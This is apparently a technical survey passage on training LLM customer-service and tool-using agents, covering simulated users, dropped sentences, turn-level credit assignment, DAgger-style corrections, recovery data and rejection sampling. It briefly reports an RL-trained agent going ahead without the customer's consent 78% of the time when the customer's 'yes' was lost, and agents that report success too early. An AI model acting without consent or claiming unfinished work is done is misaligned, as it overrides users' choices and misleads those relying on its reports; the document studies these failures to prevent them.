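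Human readers judged 80.4% of the personas to be people, compared with 80.0% of the actual people and 46.5% of the standard simulated users. To test the personas' value for training, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 31-billion-parameter model on successful conversations. One copy was trained only on conversations with the standard simulator, and the other on a mix that included conversations with the personas. Both used the same amount of data, number of training steps and other settings.

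In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks and the other agent completed 29.5%. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative improvement of "+23%". Treating the chats as independent gives a rough 95% interval from −5 to +19 points, so the result is encouraging but could be chance. Comparing the agents within each task showed a larger advantage, about twice the odds of success, but the paper reports no interval for it. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the agent trained on the mixture and 18.6% of chats with the other agent.

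These live users weren't behaving entirely naturally, either. At each turn, the study's software suggested a cooperative response and a resistant one, such as withholding a detail or doubting the agent. Participants wrote their own messages, but the resistant suggestions may have made them act more like the personas in the training data.

Tests with simulated difficult users suggest that the benefit was narrow. On retail tasks, average success rose from 21.3% to 25.0%, or six more successes in 160 attempts. Five of the six were with confused users, and success did not improve with incoherent or impatient ones.

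Phan and colleagues instead built a new simulator, MIMESIS. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict people's next messages, then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used RL to teach it 13 behaviours found in those conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements late, contradicting oneself and refusing to answer a clarifying question.

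They then trained two agents with the same RL objective, one with GPT-5.5 as the user and the other with MIMESIS, and tested both with nine other simulators across eight environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent. It is therefore unlikely to have merely adapted to the quirks of the simulator it trained with. But all nine comparisons use the same two agents, so a lucky training run could still explain the difference, and neither agent was tested with people.

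Adding private feedback improved the average further, to 31.1. MIMESIS writes a hidden thought before each message, and a coaching model used these thoughts to note how the agent could have responded better. The agent was not given the thoughts or the notes during testing.

### Training with sentences removed

The obvious next step is to train with users who leave things out. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues did this by removing parts of the user's replies before they reached the agent. The simulated user wrote a normal reply, and a program then gave each sentence a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The program always left the user's opening message intact. In one example, a customer asks to return a water bottle and gives her order number, but the agent receives only the request and the refund instructions. The customer doesn't know that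 anything is missing.

This kept the user's goal, knowledge and personality the same, which a prompt such as "be vague" might not. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on two sets of tasks, τ²-bench's shop and ToolWOZ, which involves booking restaurants, hotels and trains. They used GRPO, a common RL method, and tested each agent with every level of loss. These are the 4B model's success rates:

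| Training users | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% of sentences lost | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture of 0%, 20% and 40% | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
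| Gradual rise from 0% to 40% | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Every agent did worse when replies were missing sentences, and training under the same conditions did little to help. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with 40% sentence loss did slightly worse at 40% loss than the one trained with complete replies, and 6.8 points worse when nothing was missing. On ToolWOZ, the best agents trained with missing sentences gained about 3 points, less than the 6.1-point difference among three runs of one configuration with the smaller model. The 2B model instead gained 5.6 points on τ²-bench from training with 40% loss, but this was also within the noise.

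Bao and colleagues also compared agents at several stages of training. On τ²-bench, the 4B agents trained with a fixed level of loss scored lower than the agent trained with complete replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 7.2 points. The comparisons reuse the same few training runs, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be, but they make it unlikely that a benefit on that benchmark was missed.

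Training with complete replies had the serious side effect of making the agent more likely to act without the customer's consent. When the customer's "yes" got lost, the untrained 4B agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The verifier doesn't check for missing confirmations, so a developer who wants the agent to wait for consent has to add that check.

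### Why asking more questions didn't help

An agent that misses part of a user's reply could ask the user to repeat it. In tests on ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues added a prompt that warned the agent that replies might be incomplete and told it to ask for a repeat before using a tool. The agent then asked five times as often after losing a sentence. At 40% loss, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for the agent trained with complete replies, but both changes were within the noise.

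To find out why, the researchers copied 150 unfinished conversations at points where a useful detail seemed to have been lost, and continued each one in several ways:

| Change to the conversation | Average gain | Share of the gain from restoring the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the lost reply | 11.0 points | 100% |
| Ask the user once to repeat it | 4.5 points | 41% |
| Ask whenever anything is lost | 1.3 points | 12% |
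| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 points | 14% |

Asking one question at the right moment recovered much more of the possible gain than asking constantly. Many of the lost sentences didn't matter to the task, and each conversation allowed only 16 agent turns, so needless questions probably used up turns the agent needed for the booking. The researchers later found that they had mislabelled some of the lost details. In the 105 conversations with correct labels, asking once recovered 25% of the possible gain.

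To choose the right moment, the agent must know what information it lacks. When Bao and colleagues asked the 4B agents which booking details the customer hadn't provided, the agents listed 62% to 65% of the missing details, but also 53% to 58% of those the customer had already given. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those already given. The labelling errors affect these figures too, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the small agents had trouble keeping track of the conversation.

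Asking too few questions was even less of a problem in the τ²-bench shop. When an order number or similar identifier was lost, the agent being trained already asked for something in 76% of cases, and it eventually received 94% of the lost identifiers. Unrecovered identifiers accounted for only about one point of the 12.7-point drop in success.

Rewarding the agent for recovering lost information didn't help either. In most groups of attempts, the bonus added no signal beyond the ordinary task reward. The researchers also tried rewarding accurate written notes about the conversation, but the notes' accuracy had almost no relation to whether the booking succeeded.

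### Giving credit to individual turns

GRPO has difficulty teaching good timing because it judges conversations as a whole. Attempt $i$ at a task, with reward $R_i$, gets the credit

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that task. Every turn in the attempt gets the same credit. If the booking succeeds, GRPO reinforces a pointless repeated search as much as the question that recovered the missing date.

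Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, also compares individual turns. Before each action, the agent writes hidden notes on what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. A program reduces these notes to a short description of the situation: the current task, which details are known, and how the last tool call turned out. When at least three attempts reach the same situation, STAGPO compares what happened next. For turn $t$ of an attempt that ends at turn $T$, it calculates

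$$G_{i,t}=0.95^{\,T-t}R_i,\qquad A_{i,t}=A_i+\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar G$ is the average of $G$ over the turns in that situation. The power of 0.95 favours actions that lead to success sooner. The method also limits the added term to between −3 and 3.

Suppose that four of eight attempts succeed, so $\sigma=0.5$. In three of the eight, the agent has found a restaurant but doesn't know which day to book, as in an example from the paper:

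| Next action | Turns left | Result | $G$ | Credit under GRPO | Credit under STAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | 3 | Booked | 0.857 | +1 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day | 5 | Booked | 0.774 | +1 | +1.46 |
| Tries to book without it | 11 | Failed | 0 | −1 | −2.09 |

This works even if the agent's notes are incorrect, as long as they are consistent enough for the program to match similar situations.

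On ToolWOZ with 40% loss in training and testing, the 2B model reached 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. The 4B model reached 81.5% and 74.8%. These comparisons aren't quite equal, because STAGPO began with brief SFT on 33 of the model's own successful conversations and GRPO didn't. The appendix allows a fairer comparison, in which both methods begin with that SFT. It also shows whether training with lost sentences helps under each method:

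| Model and method | Trained with complete replies | Trained with 40% lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 67.1% | 62.5% | −4.6 |
| 2B, STAGPO | 72.9% | 76.8% | +3.9 |
| 4B, GRPO | 80.6% | 77.2% | −3.4 |
| 4B, STAGPO | 80.8% | 81.5% | +0.7 |

All the success rates were measured with 40% of sentences lost during testing. For the 2B model, training with lost sentences lowered the success rate under the other method but raised it under STAGPO, and all three STAGPO runs with lost sentences beat both runs with complete replies. For the 4B model, the gain is too small to count as evidence, especially as each figure comes from one run. The two methods were almost equal for that model when the replies in training were complete.

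Comparing turns was essential. A 2B agent that wrote the notes but trained without the comparisons reached only 60.1%. The initial SFT also mattered. Without it, STAGPO scored 67.1%, below GRPO's 72.0%. The SFT seems to have made the agent's notes consistent enough for the program to find more matching situations.

STAGPO's advantage in the τ²-bench shop is less clear than the main results suggest. The paper reports that it beat GRPO by 16.6 points for the 2B model, but when both methods started with the same SFT, the difference was only 1 point on a test of 24 tasks.

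### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Change in the training users | Training method | Test users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Prompted user replaced by one fine-tuned on real messages | GRPO | 283 people | Preferred in 57.3% of comparisons |
| Chopra and colleagues | Varied personas added | SFT | 36 people | Success up 6.9 points |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 replaced by MIMESIS | GRPO | Nine simulators | Average score up 3.4 points |
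| Bao and colleagues | Sentences removed from replies | GRPO | One simulator, with and without lost sentences | No gain beyond noise |

The training method can't fully explain the difference in results, because two of the studies that found a benefit also used GRPO. The choice between real and simulated test users can't fully explain it either, because Phan and colleagues found a benefit with simulated ones. Model size doesn't separate the studies, since Suh and colleagues' 3B assistant was between Bao and colleagues' two models in size, although it had no tools to manage. A larger agent might still benefit more from incomplete replies, because gpt-oss-120b was much better at recognising missing details.

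The most likely explanation is that an agent can learn more from varied user behaviour than from removed information. An impatient or forgetful user still responds to what the agent does, so the agent can learn that a shorter question or an offer to look up the order gets a better result. Bao and colleagues' program removed sentences from the user's replies regardless of what the agent had said, and could remove the answer even when the agent had asked the user to repeat something. These losses also made success rarer in training. In the τ²-bench shop, the 4B agent's average reward late in training was about 55% with complete replies and 36% with 40% loss.

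This would also explain why the training method mattered so much in Bao and colleagues' experiment. When success depends partly on which sentences happen to get through, a reward for the whole conversation is a poor measure of which turns were good. STAGPO reduces the effect of chance by comparing turns in similar situations.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Repeated runs on ToolWOZ differed by more than Phan and colleagues' 3.4-point gain, so a gain of that size would be hard to detect there. The 4B agent trained on a mixture of complete and incomplete replies did score 3.2 points higher at 40% loss than the one trained only on complete replies. The τ²-bench results for fixed levels of loss are harder to attribute to noise, because most of them were negative.

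A direct test would be to train copies of one agent by the same method, using varied personas, missing sentences, or both, and then have the same people use every copy. The test should also include unmarked omissions, such as a customer forgetting to mention the second item on her order, because an agent that sees "[inaudible]" already knows something is missing.

Until somebody runs that test, the shop's developer has better evidence for adding varied personas to existing tasks than for deleting parts of customers' messages. Keeping ordinary, complete conversations in the mixture, as Chopra and colleagues did, would be sensible. Customers who change their goal or ask for the impossible need separate tasks, because a persona that leaves the goal unchanged can't teach the agent what to do when the right outcome is different.

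## Including failures and recoveries

An agent trained only on flawless demonstrations of the bottle exchange has no example to follow after a rejected item number, a misread price or a call that times out. Developers can supply such examples by adding recovery trajectories, which contain an error at the start or partway through and end with it repaired.

### How one mistake leads to more

Researchers training robots and game-playing programs met this problem well before language-model agents existed. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that imitates an expert over a task of $T$ steps. In the situations the expert reaches, the learner chooses wrongly at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon_t$, and the average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps is $\epsilon$.

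Until its first mistake, the learner stays in the expert's situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. That makes $T-t+1$ wrong steps, including the first. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon.$$

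With a 1% error rate at every step, the sum on the left is 0.55 for a 10-step task, 2.1 for 20 steps and 8.2 for 40. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the sum. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite problems in which errors do grow this way.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations and lets it attempt the task. The expert then gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, including those it reached by mistake. The developer adds these actions to the dataset, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

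To see why this helps, suppose the learner handles the first few steps of a task and the expert finishes it. Let $u$ be the largest loss that one wrong choice can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Giving the learner one more step then adds a loss of at most $u$ times its chance of getting that step wrong. After $T$ such changes the learner does the whole task, so its total extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is its average error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If that rate is 1% and each mistake loses two steps, the learner loses at most 0.8 steps on a 40-step task instead of 8.2.

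The improvement depends on whether the expert can repair the mistake. If the shop's agent enters an invalid item number, it can recover with one extra call. But once the agent has used an order's only permitted change on the wrong bottle, even an expert can't fix the mistake, and $u$ can be as large as the rest of the task. For errors like this, the developer needs examples of checking before the call more than examples of what to do afterwards.

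### Why the quadratic penalty isn't inevitable

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner can avoid quadratic growth using demonstrations alone. If a candidate model would depart from the expert somewhere in one conversation out of ten, the chance that 100 demonstrations all fail to expose it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 3 in 100,000. The chance is the same whether the conversations have 10 steps or 40, because the extra steps add both opportunities to make a wrong choice and opportunities to detect one.

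If training picks, from $M$ candidate models, one that fits all $n$ demonstrations, that model will depart from the expert in at most roughly $\log M/n$ of conversations. A departure can affect at most all $T$ steps of a conversation, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most roughly $T\log M/n$, which grows only linearly with $T$. If only success on the whole task counts, the bound does not depend on $T$.

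This result requires training to maximise the probability of the expert's choices and one model to handle every step, which is how developers normally fine-tune language models. At least one candidate must also be able to match the expert, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one. Finally, the expert must always choose the same action in the same situation. A teacher model that samples its responses doesn't do this, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can then return unless mistakes are repairable.

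They also prove that without further assumptions, corrections in situations the learner itself reaches can't give a better guarantee than demonstrations, although they expect corrections to help in practice. Developers therefore have to find out by experiment whether a particular agent needs recovery data.

A language-model agent can face an unfamiliar situation even when the stored data match the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that the model chooses each action from all its earlier reasoning, calls and results, which can differ from those in the demonstrations. In its method, the student model starts a task and a stronger model takes over at a random turn. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) instead mixes the two models turn by turn and trains the student on the stronger model's answers. An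 8B agent trained this way solved 29.8% of software tasks, more than the published SWE-Gym-32B. That comparison is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, since the two systems presumably differ in other ways too.

### Kinds of failure

Failures differ in where they come from and how long they take to show. Both affect what the agent has to learn.

| Source | Invented example from the shop | When it shows | What the agent should do |
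|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, with an error message | The order lookup times out | At once | Try again or use another tool |
| Tool, without one | The stock lookup returns yesterday's figures | When the exchange fails | Check the stock again |
| Agent's decision, rejected | It sends an item number that doesn't exist | At once | Find the right number |
| Agent's decision, accepted | It saves the wrong delivery address | When the parcel goes astray | Compare the saved address with the customer's message |
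| Earlier hidden error | It works out a refund from a price it misread ten steps ago | When the customer questions the amount | Trace the figure back and redo what depends on it |

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine kinds of tool failure. Six produce an error message, such as a timeout or a rejected login, and prevent the call from running. The other three let the call run but return partial, outdated or false data.

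Errors in the agent's own decisions need a different classification. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed attempts by six agents that operate a simulated desktop computer, and had people label the cause of each failure.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | Counts ten award categories as nine and orders nine trophies |
| Termination | 23.5% | Runs out of steps, or reports success too early |
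| Planning | 21.2% | Opens the 2023 tax return when the task needs the 2024 one |
| Execution | 19.1% | Types a post into the browser's search bar |

Planning and perception errors together caused 57.3% of failures, but the errors in existing training sets are mostly execution errors, such as wrong clicks. These account for an estimated 84.3% of root causes in AgentNet, which consists of human demonstrations with some of the mistakes left in, and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, which uses injected errors. Both estimates come from samples of 100 trajectories. A developer could therefore train on thousands of errors that include relatively few of the planning and perception errors behind most agent failures.

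The errors also took a long time to show, with a median delay of 17 steps, and 78.1% became evident at least three steps after they happened. In 60% of cases, the evidence appeared only at the final step, so the measured delay depends partly on when the agent stopped. Judging by the number of test runs, about 83% of the erroneous states came from three open models that are much weaker than the other agents tested, so a stronger agent may have a different mix of errors.

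### Tracing an error and verifying its repair

To trace a hidden error, Hu and colleagues needed the correct value at each point in a task. They had a language model turn existing desktop tasks into graphs of operations, such as looking up an order or adding two amounts. Running a graph on a fresh copy of the desktop gives the correct intermediate values and final records. The conversion passed its checks for 135 of 184 tasks.

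A program then joined tasks so that the agent had to find a value through earlier work instead of reading it in the instruction. An early mistake could therefore spread to later steps. The researchers tested each joined task by changing intermediate values, and kept it only if its checks caught at least half of the changes. This left 477 workflows, typically with three tasks and 22 operations.

When an agent failed a workflow, the program compared its attempt with the correct values to find the root cause, which was the earliest uncorrected action that made the attempt fail. The researchers repaired any unrelated mistakes before that point, so that each example contained only one error. They then replayed the attempt and stopped it 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. They discarded any replay that didn't reproduce the recorded state.

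Each of these states can become a training example once a model has recovered from the error. The researchers had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model they planned to train, continue from the state with a hint about which step was wrong. In the shop, the hint might be that the agent read the wrong bottle's price at step 6. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence that conflicted with that step, and the last hint also identified the affected records. If all of these attempts failed, a teacher model got one attempt. The researchers kept the first continuation that the final verifier accepted and removed the hint from the training example.

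Removing the hint makes the model learn to notice the error as well as repair it. However, a continuation that goes straight to the wrong record without a visible reason would teach the model to guess. Hu and colleagues also deleted information that could only have come from a hint. They ended up with 8,577 recovery trajectories, averaging 60 steps each, from 377 workflows.

### Recoveries compared with successes

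Without recovery training, the six agents rarely repaired their own errors. GPT 5.5 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when it took over at a point 20 steps after the error. Success from a clean start was a poor guide to how well an agent handled errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original desktop tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed attempts.

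Agents often pointed out a mistake but left the affected records unchanged or repaired only some of its consequences. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent had noticed the problem, compared with 12.2% when it hadn't.

Hu and colleagues tested whether recovery data help more than ordinary successes. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on recoveries and another on the same amount of text from successful attempts at the same workflows. In the last three columns, a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

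| Training data | Errors noticed | Recoveries completed | Original desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful attempts | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries helped much more than training on successes, even on tasks that started without an error. The web tasks use applications that weren't in the training environment, so the gain on them didn't come only from familiarity with the simulated desktop. Agents also make mistakes on ordinary tasks, and learning to recover from those mistakes could account for much of the gain.

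Complete recovery remained rare, at 1.9%. The training mainly helped the model notice errors and make partial progress. Neither the original model nor the trained one completed a task when it took control 20 or more steps after the error. At 25 steps, the agent could no longer see the screenshot that showed the mistake, because it could see only 20 screenshots. It would have had to go back to the application and work out what had happened.

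Every recovery example began with an error, so the model could also have learned to question earlier work that was correct. Hu and colleagues don't report how often it did this. The better results from a clean start suggest that any such habit did little harm there, but a shop agent that keeps rechecking a correct order would annoy customers. Adding some interrupted attempts without errors to the training data would guard against this.

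### Making the tools fail

Developers can train agents on failed attempts without repairing them, for example by keeping a stronger model's useful steps or turning the failure into a new task. But training an agent to recover requires both a failure and a repair. The failure can come from a deliberately broken tool, a mistake the agent makes during training, or a whole attempt that went wrong.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) inserted tool errors into recorded trajectories, cut each trajectory off at the error, and had GPT-5 write the recovery. This produced more than 50,000 training trajectories. The finished agent also had a lookup table of over 55 failures, each with a suitable response. When a tool failed, the agent found the most similar failure in the table and used the response listed for it.

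The table shows the share of tool failures from which four models recovered. The first column of results is for models trained on an existing dataset of successful trajectories.

| Model | Successes only | PALADIN without the lookup table | PALADIN with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
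| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

For three models, training on recoveries by itself raised scores by about 29 to 40 points. For Llama, it did no better than training on successes, and the whole gain came from the lookup table. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so agents may have scored well partly because they recovered the way GPT-5 would. The trained agents often needed more steps than the untrained ones.

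Random tool errors can also make an agent that always tries again look robust, if the error disappears on the next call. The same agent would get stuck on an error that persists. Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance which response each task requires. In some tasks the original tool will work again, in others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest nothing will work and the agent should hand the problem to someone else.

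One study used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. During training, the model received notes listing alternative tools, rules for when to retry or give up, and estimates of how often each kind of failure could be overcome. The study then tested the model on 402 held-out tasks in which 40% of ordinary tool calls could fail, up to a limit.

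| Model | Success without failures | Success with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| RL | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| RL, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

On the full set of tasks, the notes helped more than training. Even a fixed version without the estimates from training tasks raised success from 23.2% to 33.7%, while standard SFT and GRPO made almost no difference. The shop's developer should probably write down which tools can replace one another before training the agent to recover. Training was more useful when a tool returned false information without an error message. In those cases, RL raised success by 10.5 points, while the notes lowered it by 4.6.

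Each trained model comes from a single RL run, and the learned behaviour transferred only slightly to other work, with gains of 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use. The agent also earned no reward for stopping when nothing worked, so the study can't show that it learned to do this. In these simulations, a call that times out never changes the records. A real shop might complete an exchange and lose only the reply, and trying again could then make a second, unwanted change. The developer should include both kinds of timeout and show the agent reading the order before it retries.

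### Using the agent's current mistakes

An agent's mistakes change as it learns, so a fixed collection of errors can go out of date. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead creates recovery practice during RL. The agent makes several attempts at a request, as in ordinary GRPO. When an attempt contains a wrong call, a second model writes an error message for that call. Starting with the most recent errors, the agent then makes several new attempts from a conversation that includes the wrong call and the message, and GRPO reinforces the better ones.

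The model that writes the error messages is given the correct call, so it could reveal the answer. The researchers trained it to describe the problem without doing so, and human reviewers found no leak in 96 of 100 messages. Much of the benefit came from making the messages specific. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on multi-turn tool use was 42.75% with GRPO, 44.00% when every error produced the same generic message, and 46.75% with specific messages. The agent also recovered from a larger share of errors, 5.7 points more than with GRPO.

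Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because the new method outscored GRPO when both had the same number of training updates. The scores were 46.75% and 41.75% with 432 updates each, and 46.12% and 43.75% with 312 each. Both runs of the new method included 234 ordinary updates, leaving 198 corrective updates in the longer run and 78 in the shorter one. The shorter run scored almost as well as the longer one, so most of the benefit came from a fairly small amount of recovery practice.

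With recovery practice, success also rose in τ-bench's shop, from GRPO's 39.1% to 51.3%. In the τ²-bench shop it rose from 28.1% to 36.8%, but another variant of GRPO without recovery practice reached 39.5%.

The method covers only errors that produce a message immediately. It treats any call that doesn't fully match the correct one as an error and supplies a message. But a real shop would accept an exchange for the wrong bottle if that bottle was in stock. Practice with such messages could teach the agent that a call without an error message was right.

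### Resuming failed attempts

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) train command-line agents to continue from failed attempts. They save the state of the machine at the end of each failed attempt, including any damaged files and half-finished work. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then tries to complete the task from that state. The researchers tell it that the attempt failed but not why. They keep about 10,000 recoveries after removing those that failed the verifier, broke the task's rules or repeated useless commands.

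They used 6,000 of these for SFT and the tasks behind the other 4,000 for RL. During RL, they also saved some of the agent's new failures and had it try 16 times to recover from each one. Every update combined eight ordinary tasks with two recovery tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the original 9-billion-parameter model solved 20.2% of tasks. The score was 25.8% after SFT, 28.0% with standard GRPO and 34.8% with recovery tasks added to RL.

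The scores are consistent with a test of 89 tasks, so the last difference is about six tasks. The final model also improved on competition mathematics, which involves no damaged files to repair. This suggests that some of its overall gain came from better general reasoning. The trained agent still recovered from at most 32% of errors of each type, except for mistakes in using commands.

During recovery practice, the prompt includes a statement that the previous attempt failed. This is good practice for repairing mistakes but poor practice for noticing them, since a shop agent isn't told when it has saved the wrong address.

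| Method | Source of the failure | What signals the failure in training | Source of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALADIN | Errors inserted into tool results | The tool's response | GPT-5 |
| Fission-GRPO | The agent's latest wrong calls | A simulated error message | The agent, through RL |
| ReTerm | The agent's failed attempts | A statement that the attempt failed | A stronger model, then the agent through RL |
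| CUA-Recovery | Six agents' failed attempts | Only what the history and screen show | The agent with hidden hints, or a teacher |

No study has compared these methods on the same tasks with the same model, and their scores come from different tests. For the shop, injected errors would cover a broken order lookup well, but a saved wrong address needs examples like those in CUA-Recovery, where the agent receives no warning. These examples are also the hardest to make, because the developer has to know the correct value at every step. An easier option is to resume failed attempts as ReTerm does, but remove the statement about the failure from some of the examples.

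### Keeping mistakes out of the training loss

A recovery trajectory contains the mistake as well as the repair. SFT normally makes every action in an example more likely, so an agent trained to send a wrong item number and then correct it may start sending more wrong numbers. To prevent this, the developer can leave the mistake in the conversation but exclude it from the training loss, the quantity that training reduces:

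$$-\sum_i m_i\log p(a_i\mid h_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's reasoning and action at turn $i$, $h_i$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to $a_i$. The developer sets $m_i$ to 0 for a wrong turn and 1 for a correct one. The turn with the wrong item number then adds nothing to the sum, but it remains part of $h_i$ when the agent learns to look up the right one.

Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, measured how much this matters. GPT-4o generated text environments and trajectories, each with at least two errors that the agent later corrected. The researchers trained copies of the same model on 8,000 examples. One copy learned only from the correct turns and another from all turns. A third learned from newly generated trajectories that contained no errors or corrections. These are the success rates in five test environments, of which PDDL consists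 of planning puzzles and Jericho of text adventures:

| Training | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors excluded from the loss | 48.5% | 37.1% | 7.7% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Errors included in the loss | 29.9% | 23.2% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| No errors or corrections | 49.3% | 30.4% | 5.5% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

In three of the five environments, the model that learned from the mistakes scored clearly below the one that had seen none, so careless use of recovery data can be worse than leaving it out. With the errors excluded, recovery data helped in four environments and made little difference in ALFWorld. Fu and colleagues note that earlier research reached the opposite conclusion about training on errors, and they limit their own conclusion to this kind of agent training.

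The method depends on knowing which turns are wrong. In a check of 100 turns, people disagreed with 6% of GPT-4's "correct" labels and 18% of its "wrong" ones. The loss therefore still includes some mistakes and excludes some good turns.

ReTerm and CUA-Recovery compute the loss only on what follows the stronger model's takeover, so they don't need to label individual turns. This also excludes the good steps in the failed attempt, but ordinary demonstrations can teach those. Excluding the earlier turns doesn't remove new mistakes the stronger model makes during the repair, which is one reason Xie and colleagues filter out recoveries that keep repeating a failed command. Injected timeouts are easier to handle because the agent's call was correct and can stay in the loss.

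## Training on the agent's own successes

Recovery data take a lot of work to make. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is much easier for a developer who has a set of tasks and a verifier. The agent attempts each task several times, the verifier discards the failures, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining attempts. The fine-tuned agent can then make the attempts for another round.

In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), filtering out failures raised the average score of a GLM-4.6 model fine-tuned on 1,181 self-generated trajectories from 0.205 to 0.421 across five benchmarks. But keeping only successes also skews the training data toward easy tasks.

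### How the filter skews the data

Suppose the shop's agent practises three kinds of task, making ten attempts at each. It succeeds nine times at looking up an order, five times at exchanging an item, and once at completing an exchange after a tool has failed. The verifier keeps only the successes, so the three kinds make up 60%, 33% and 7% of the training data, although each supplied a third of the attempts.

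If $w_i$ is the share of attempts at tasks of kind $i$ and $s_i$ is the success rate, that kind's share of the kept attempts is

$$q_i=\frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_j w_j s_j}.$$

In the earlier example, the filter would change the mix from 70% ordinary requests, 20% changes of mind and 10% tool failures to 86%, 11% and 3%.

The developer can reduce the skew by keeping only one success per task. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s_i)^8$, which is almost 100% for lookups and exchanges and 57% for exchanges with a failed tool. These three kinds of task then make up 39%, 39% and 22% of the data.

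A task that the agent never solves contributes no training examples. Extra attempts help when success is rare, but not when it is impossible. At a success rate of one in 1,000, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of producing at least one example, while 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance.

Keeping one success per task doesn't correct the skew in how the agent solves each task. Suppose a tool fails in half of the attempts at a task, and the agent succeeds in 90% of the attempts without a failure and 20% of those with one. Only 18% of the successes then contain a tool failure, so a developer who picks a success at random will usually get one without a failure. Recovery datasets can supply the missing examples.

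The filter can remove most tasks. For *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, and between 13,078 and 14,159 attempts per harness passed every test. In each harness, at least 73% of the tasks therefore supplied no example. Some developers add filters that could increase the skew. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes sampling four answers per question from a model trained with RL, and favouring questions for which the retained answers agree. This guards against lucky guesses, but the model's answers are more likely to agree on easy questions.

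### Useful steps in failed attempts

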